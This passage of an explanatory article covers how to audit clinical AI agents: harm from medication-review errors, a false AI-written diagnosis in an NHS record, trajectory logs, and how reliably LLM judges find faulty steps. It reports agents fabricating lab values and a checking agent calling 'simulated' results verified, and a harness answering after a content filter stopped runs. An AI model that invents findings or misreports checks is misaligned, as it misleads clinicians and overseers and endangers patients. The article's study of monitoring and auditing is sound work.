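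The clinician also graded the harm each failure would have caused if someone had followed the faulty advice without review. About 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, advice to abruptly stop a drug that controlled a patient's heart rate, could have caused severe harm. Medication reviews mostly concern long-term treatment, so failures in emergency care may be more harmful than these figures suggest.

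All these results depend on one clinician, who saw the model's answers before judging the patients. Normand and colleagues tested whether this mattered by running the model again. For patients in whom it had first found no problem, the model reported a problem in 37% of the repeat runs. They calculated that in roughly 88% of cases a fresh run would agree with the clinician about whether there was a problem, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician had seen. The gap suggests that seeing the model's answers influenced the clinician, so the perfect detection rate is probably too high.

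### A false record that a reviewer had spotted

Even a reviewer who notices a mistake may not keep it out of the chart. In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the error to a summary in the man's medical record that was labeled as coming from Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health.

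The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. According to the summary, he had chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and was taking several medicines at stated doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

Annie was not an autonomous agent. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that the tool only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before filing it. A staff member had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS worker replied that such errors are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

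In this case, the reviewer recognised the error, but the safeguard still failed at the last click, under ordinary working conditions. Evidence from real workplaces can reveal this kind of failure. A benchmark that scores only the software would miss it, and so would harm rates estimated from old records, such as those of Chen and colleagues.

But one report can't show that an error was a one-off. This one came to light because the false diabetes diagnosis apparently triggered a letter, the patient knew he was healthy, and a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the next day. If the summary had contained only the false heart disease diagnosis, there might have been no letter. An older patient with several illnesses might not have questioned a false diagnosis.

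The number of reports depends on how many errors people notice and how many of those they report. If staff notice half of all errors and report a fifth of the ones they notice, ten reports stand for 100 errors. Reports could also fall while the software stays the same, because staff who come to trust a tool may check it less carefully. A hospital could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in the software.

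Hospitals may not be able to find an agent's mistakes by searching their routine records. Before asking a clinician to grade their model, Normand and colleagues checked whether records could show which patients had a medication problem. Patients' medicines had changed within three months after 30.8% of the past medication reviews that doctors had coded as finding a problem, and after 30.2% of those coded as finding none. Because the two rates were nearly the same, the researchers could not use the codes as a reference standard.

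## How a trajectory audit is carried out and how far its judges can be trusted

A hospital's routine records may not reveal an agent's mistakes, so someone has to examine the agent's runs directly. Ordinary software can do part of a trajectory audit and an LLM judge can do much of the rest cheaply, but current models often fail to find the step where a run first went wrong.

### Auditing one refill

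The refill request from the opening section is small enough to audit in full. The clinic renews the tablet at the latest prescribed dose if a kidney test result from the past year is above a set limit and none of the patient's other medicines interact with the tablet. The chart has a January order for 20 mg and a June order for 10 mg. Suppose the agent copies the June order, doesn't check the kidney test or the interactions, and reports that it has renewed 10 mg and that kidney function is normal.

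The audit depends on a complete log of every tool call and its parameters, every result in full, timestamps and any human approval. If the log records only that a medication search succeeded, nobody can tell later which orders the agent saw. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, also want the log to include the agent's checks on its own work.

Clinicians write the standard for judging the agent's steps before the run, because a reviewer who already knows that the final answer was right may excuse the way the agent reached it. The standard can be a list of required and prohibited steps, as in CliniCARE-Bench. The agent should receive the same clinical rules, or the audit will penalise it for breaking rules it never saw.

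Software then applies every check that has a definite answer:

| Check | Result for this run |
|---|---|
| Every call concerns the right patient. | Pass |
| The agent retrieved all orders for the tablet. | Pass |
| It retrieved a kidney result from the past year before it wrote the order. | Fail |
| It ran the interaction checker before it wrote the order. | Fail |
| Every test result in its answer appears in the log. | Fail |
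| The chart contains one new order, for 10 mg, and no other change. | Pass |

The last row is an end-state check. This run fails three checks although its dose is right, and no model had to judge anything.

Other runs raise questions that code can't settle. For example, the interaction checker might return a warning that the agent dismisses as minor. An LLM judge then receives the warning, the medication list and the rubric, and must cite the log lines that support its verdict.

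Asking the judge a few such questions is safer than having it grade every step, because each graded step is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 75% of flawless 27-step runs ($1 - 0.95^{27} \approx 0.75$).

Clinicians grade a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 1,000 runs. Clinicians read 50 of the flagged runs and confirm an error in 30. They also read 50 of the other 800 and find an error in 5. The estimated number of faulty runs is

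$$200 \times \frac{30}{50} + 800 \times \frac{5}{50} = 120 + 80 = 200$$

The estimated total of faulty runs equals the number the judge flagged because its roughly 80 false alarms cancel out the roughly 80 faulty runs it missed. A clinic that compared only the totals would trust this judge too much. The number of missed runs is also very uncertain, since finding 5 errors in 50 runs is compatible with anywhere from about 25 to 175 missed runs.

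The final report should give process errors beside accuracy so that a clinic can see what to fix. For example, it might state that the dose was right in 950 of 1,000 renewals, but that 120 of those 950 lacked a required check. A combined score of 83% wouldn't show whether the remaining renewals had wrong doses or missing checks.

### More than one acceptable path

A rubric can give good clinical decisions a low score. One doctor might renew a patient's tablets based on last month's kidney result, while another might order a new test because the patient has felt dizzy. If the rubric requires the first doctor's steps in a fixed order, the second doctor will lose marks for taking that precaution.

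Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, address this problem in a proposal published in the journal PLOS Medicine. They want benchmarks to score three aspects of a run:

- **Action appropriateness** is whether the agent takes sensible actions at the right point. In the refill example, it should read the orders before it chooses a dose.
- **Process safety** is whether it avoids unsafe steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking for reasons against it. Skipping the kidney test would count here.
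- **Resource stewardship** is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures, referrals and costs. Ordering a new kidney test for every renewal would count here.

To allow for legitimate variation, they propose that a benchmark define an acceptable range of practice instead of a single correct path. Panels from several specialties would set the limits using guidelines, expert consensus, simulated patients and, where appropriate, the care that real patients received, and would revise them as the evidence changes. For the refill, such a range might accept either doctor's approach but rule out a renewal with no kidney result.

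This is a sensible answer, but the article contains no benchmark or data showing that it works. It also gives no rule for resolving conflicts between the scores, though a precautionary test can raise one score while lowering another. The limits may be hardest to set for potential harm, where they matter most. Clinicians' agreement on potential harm was only 0.23 in the hospital-stay study by Chen and colleagues, so two panels could easily set different limits.

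Auditors can reduce this problem by prohibiting only steps that nearly every panel member rejects, such as relying on another patient's test result. They can list contested steps separately without counting them as errors.

### Finding the faulty step

The two main tests of how well models find faulty steps are not clinical. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs that five models produced on 200 tasks, including web research and simulated customer service. People with a computer science background labelled all 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. Neutral steps include reasonable searches that found nothing useful. A step that depends on an earlier error also counts as wrong until the agent corrects that error.

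Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, studied longer and messier logs from agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. They divided each log into segments, each with one local aim, such as checking a source. Experts marked a segment as faulty if the agent introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected the path to its answer. Even among runs with a correct final answer, 36.9% contained a faulty segment.

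Each test then asked models to reproduce the human labels:

| | AgentProcessBench | Deep-research study |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | Label every step | List the faulty segments |
| Test runs | 1,000, some without errors | 1,000, all with errors |
| Best overall score | 81.6% of steps | F1 of 54.9 out of 100 |
| Best score for finding the first error | 65.8% of runs | 24.1% of runs |

F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged segments that are faulty, with recall $R$, the share of faulty segments that the judge flags:

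$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode, scored 81.6%. This is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that approved every step would have scored about 63%, going by the published shares of correct steps. Still, it was not far from human performance on single steps. When a separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without seeing any model's suggestions, their labels matched the original ones on 84% of steps. Clinicians grading medical decisions may agree less often, which would make a clinical judge's accuracy harder to measure.

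Finding the first error is the harder task, and developers need to know where that error is to fix it. The gap between 65.8% and 24.1% is partly due to differences between the test sets. AgentProcessBench also gives judges credit for recognising a run without errors, while every run in the deep-research study contained an error. Those runs had about 12 segments each, so a random guess would have been right roughly one time in 12.

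The judges did worse on longer runs. On the longest quarter of runs in AgentProcessBench, the models' scores for finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points, compared with 4 to 13 points for judging single steps. The best set-up in the deep-research study found the first error in 32% of the easy runs and 12% of the hard ones, which were longer and had subtler errors.

The judges in AgentProcessBench were too lenient overall. They overlooked small factual errors in long texts and failed to notice when an agent kept repeating a failed action. They also confused harmless exploration with mistakes, and were sometimes too strict, inventing rules and marking sound steps as violations. In the clinical studies by Chen and colleagues and by Vatanparvar and colleagues, the model judges were harsher than the clinicians. An auditor therefore can't assume that a judge will be too lenient or too harsh,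 and has to measure its bias each time.

One run in the deep-research study shows a typical miss by the judges. The agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of clues. It settled early on the wrong match, then used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. Most judges flagged this visible contradiction but not the earlier step where the agent chose the match. A judge auditing a clinical agent might similarly flag a wrong dose but overlook that the agent had opened the wrong admission ten steps earlier.

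The best scores came from a method called DRIFT, which lists each claim the agent relied on, looks for evidence of it in the log, and marks the segments that treat an unsupported claim as settled. In the refill example, it would list "kidney function is normal", find no laboratory result, and flag the statement. DRIFT raised the F1 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 21.9 to 54.9. General-purpose agent software did not work as well, and OpenAI's Codex lowered the score of one of the four models from 22.5 to 12.1.

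The results also suggest that an auditor with little time should look at the segments in which an agent decides something. Agents made errors in 61% of these, but in only 3% of the segments in which they searched. Part of this difference comes from the definition of an error, which excludes failed searches and abandoned guesses.

### Why a coherent invention can pass

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on medical reasoning in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*. Qwen3-32B wrote short chains of reasoning in answer to medical questions. The researchers then deliberately damaged the chains, and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored their quality. The chains contain no tool calls, so they resemble an agent's written explanation more than its full log.

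The quality score fell most when steps clearly didn't belong. Inserting irrelevant steps, or replacing steps with reasoning from another question, lowered it by 27% to 51%. Multiplying the numbers in a chain by a random factor between 2 and 10, or deleting key steps, lowered it by only 4% to 7%. In a prescription refill, similar errors would be changing a 10 mg dose to 100 mg or leaving out a kidney check, which could harm a patient but would barely lower the score.

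The scoring formula may explain part of this. The quality score is

$$V = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10\,(S^+ - S^-)}}$$

where $S^+$ is a weighted average of merits, with the most weight on coherence, and $S^-$ is a weighted average of two faults, invented claims (60%) and useless steps (40%). Take a chain with $S^+ = 0.85$ and no useless steps. If it invents nothing, its score is 0.9998. If 40% of its claims are inventions, $S^-$ is 0.24 and the score is still 0.998. Qwen3-8B may therefore have noticed more of the wrong numbers than the final score shows. A team that audits with a combined score should look at the parts as well.

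The judge can also miss a fabricated claim. It sees only the text, so it must recognise a false medical claim from its own knowledge, and it has little reason to doubt one that fits the rest of the argument. The researchers sorted about 87,000 chains into groups and called one group, with 12.4% of the chains, "coherent but wrong". That group's average quality score was 0.94, although Qwen3-8B itself rated over 40% of the claims as fabricated or unsupported.

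Three geriatricians rated 300 of the reasoning chains to check the quality score. The ranking by score agreed moderately with the ratings of two geriatricians and less with those of the third. Invented claims lower the score more than any other fault, but agreement was lowest on them, so the score is least trustworthy there.

An agent's log makes some fabrications easier to catch, because software can compare the agent's stated kidney value with the laboratory result in the log. The log is less useful against a false general claim, such as that a drug is safe for patients with failing kidneys. To check that claim, the judge needs the drug label, and clinicians should review a sample of the judge's verdicts.

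Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B belong to the same model family, so they may have learned the same false information. The judge may then approve the errors that the writer tends to make. Using a judge from another company should help, although models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. A better safeguard is to plant known errors in some logs and count how many the judge finds. If it finds 30 of 50 wrong doses, it misses about 40% of planted errors of that kind, though real errors may be harder to spot.

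### Where the error entered

Even when a judge correctly flags a run, developers may not know from its label what to repair. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore traced 95 failed runs back to the point where the error began. The runs came from non-clinical multi-agent systems that answered questions or wrote software.

One common label was "incorrect verification", meaning that an agent had checked something and wrongly approved it. It applied to 44 runs, but their errors had entered in five different ways. The last column gives invented refill versions:

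| How the error entered | Runs | In a refill |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 | The agent reads both orders and picks the older one. |
| Fabrication | 16 | It states a kidney value that it never looked up. |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 6 | One agent tells another that the patient takes 20 mg. |
| Misread or ignored result | 4 | It retrieves the June order but overlooks it. |
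| Defective instructions | 2 | The clinic's written rule gives the wrong kidney limit. |

A second check by another agent might fail in all five cases, but each case needs a different repair. In the 88 runs from one collection, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 37 of those runs, it entered before the step that human annotators had called decisive.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those 68 runs no agent acted on it. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. The researchers estimate that an independent judge reading this unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of all the runs. The estimate is based on what such a judge could have seen, because they did not rerun the agents with one.

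Sometimes the final answer came from the harness rather than an agent. In one group of 58 runs, a content filter at the model's provider stopped 26, and the harness then produced an answer in 25 of those. Human annotators for the original collection blamed 21 of these 25 failures on an agent that the filter hadn't stopped. An audit log should record crashes and automatic messages from the harness, or the clinic may retrain an agent to fix a software fault.

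An LLM, Claude, did all the tracing, and its agreement with human annotators using the same instructions has not been measured. Models were poor at finding the first error in the deep-research study, so Claude's placements need a human check. In 52 of the 88 runs, its placement was within one step of the human label, but that label marks something slightly different. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how errors enter runs that end in a correct answer.

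### What a log leaves out

A log doesn't show an agent's private reasoning. If the agent retrieves the kidney result and then renews the tablet, the auditor knows that the result was available but not whether it influenced the decision. The agent's written explanation doesn't prove it either way.

An auditor can use the trajectory to establish what the agent did, such as looking up the kidney result before writing the order, and should report no more than that. To find out whether the result affected the order, the auditor can run the agent on matched charts that differ only in the kidney value.

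The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists three purposes for these records: to help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, to monitor it after it reaches the market, and to monitor its operation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, which include medical devices. Not every hospital agent will count as high-risk, and the article does not require a clinician to read the logs.

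A log that meets this duty may still miss what happens between the agent and its users. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't capture. In the false diabetes diagnosis in London, for example, a log of the software's output would have shown the false summary, but not that a staff member had begun to correct it and then saved the original version.

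### Clinicians' time

Expert review is slow. In the deep-research study by Wang, Feng and colleagues, seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on 2,790 runs, or at least 45 minutes per run in total, even though language models had already proposed the likely errors. At the same rate, a clinic reviewing 100 runs a month would need 75 hours of clinicians' time. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would also need sustained work from experts.

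A clinic can reduce its clinicians' workload by having software check whatever it can, so that they can concentrate on disputed judgments, changes to the chart and a random sample of the runs that passed. Clinicians needn't read a whole log to answer a narrow question, such as whether an agent was right to dismiss a drug warning. The randomly sampled runs do need to be read in full, because they may contain errors that nobody thought to ask about.

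The clinic can also reuse the graded runs to test a new judge or a revised rubric. It will need to grade new runs when it replaces the agent, because the new agent may make mistakes that don't appear in the old ones.
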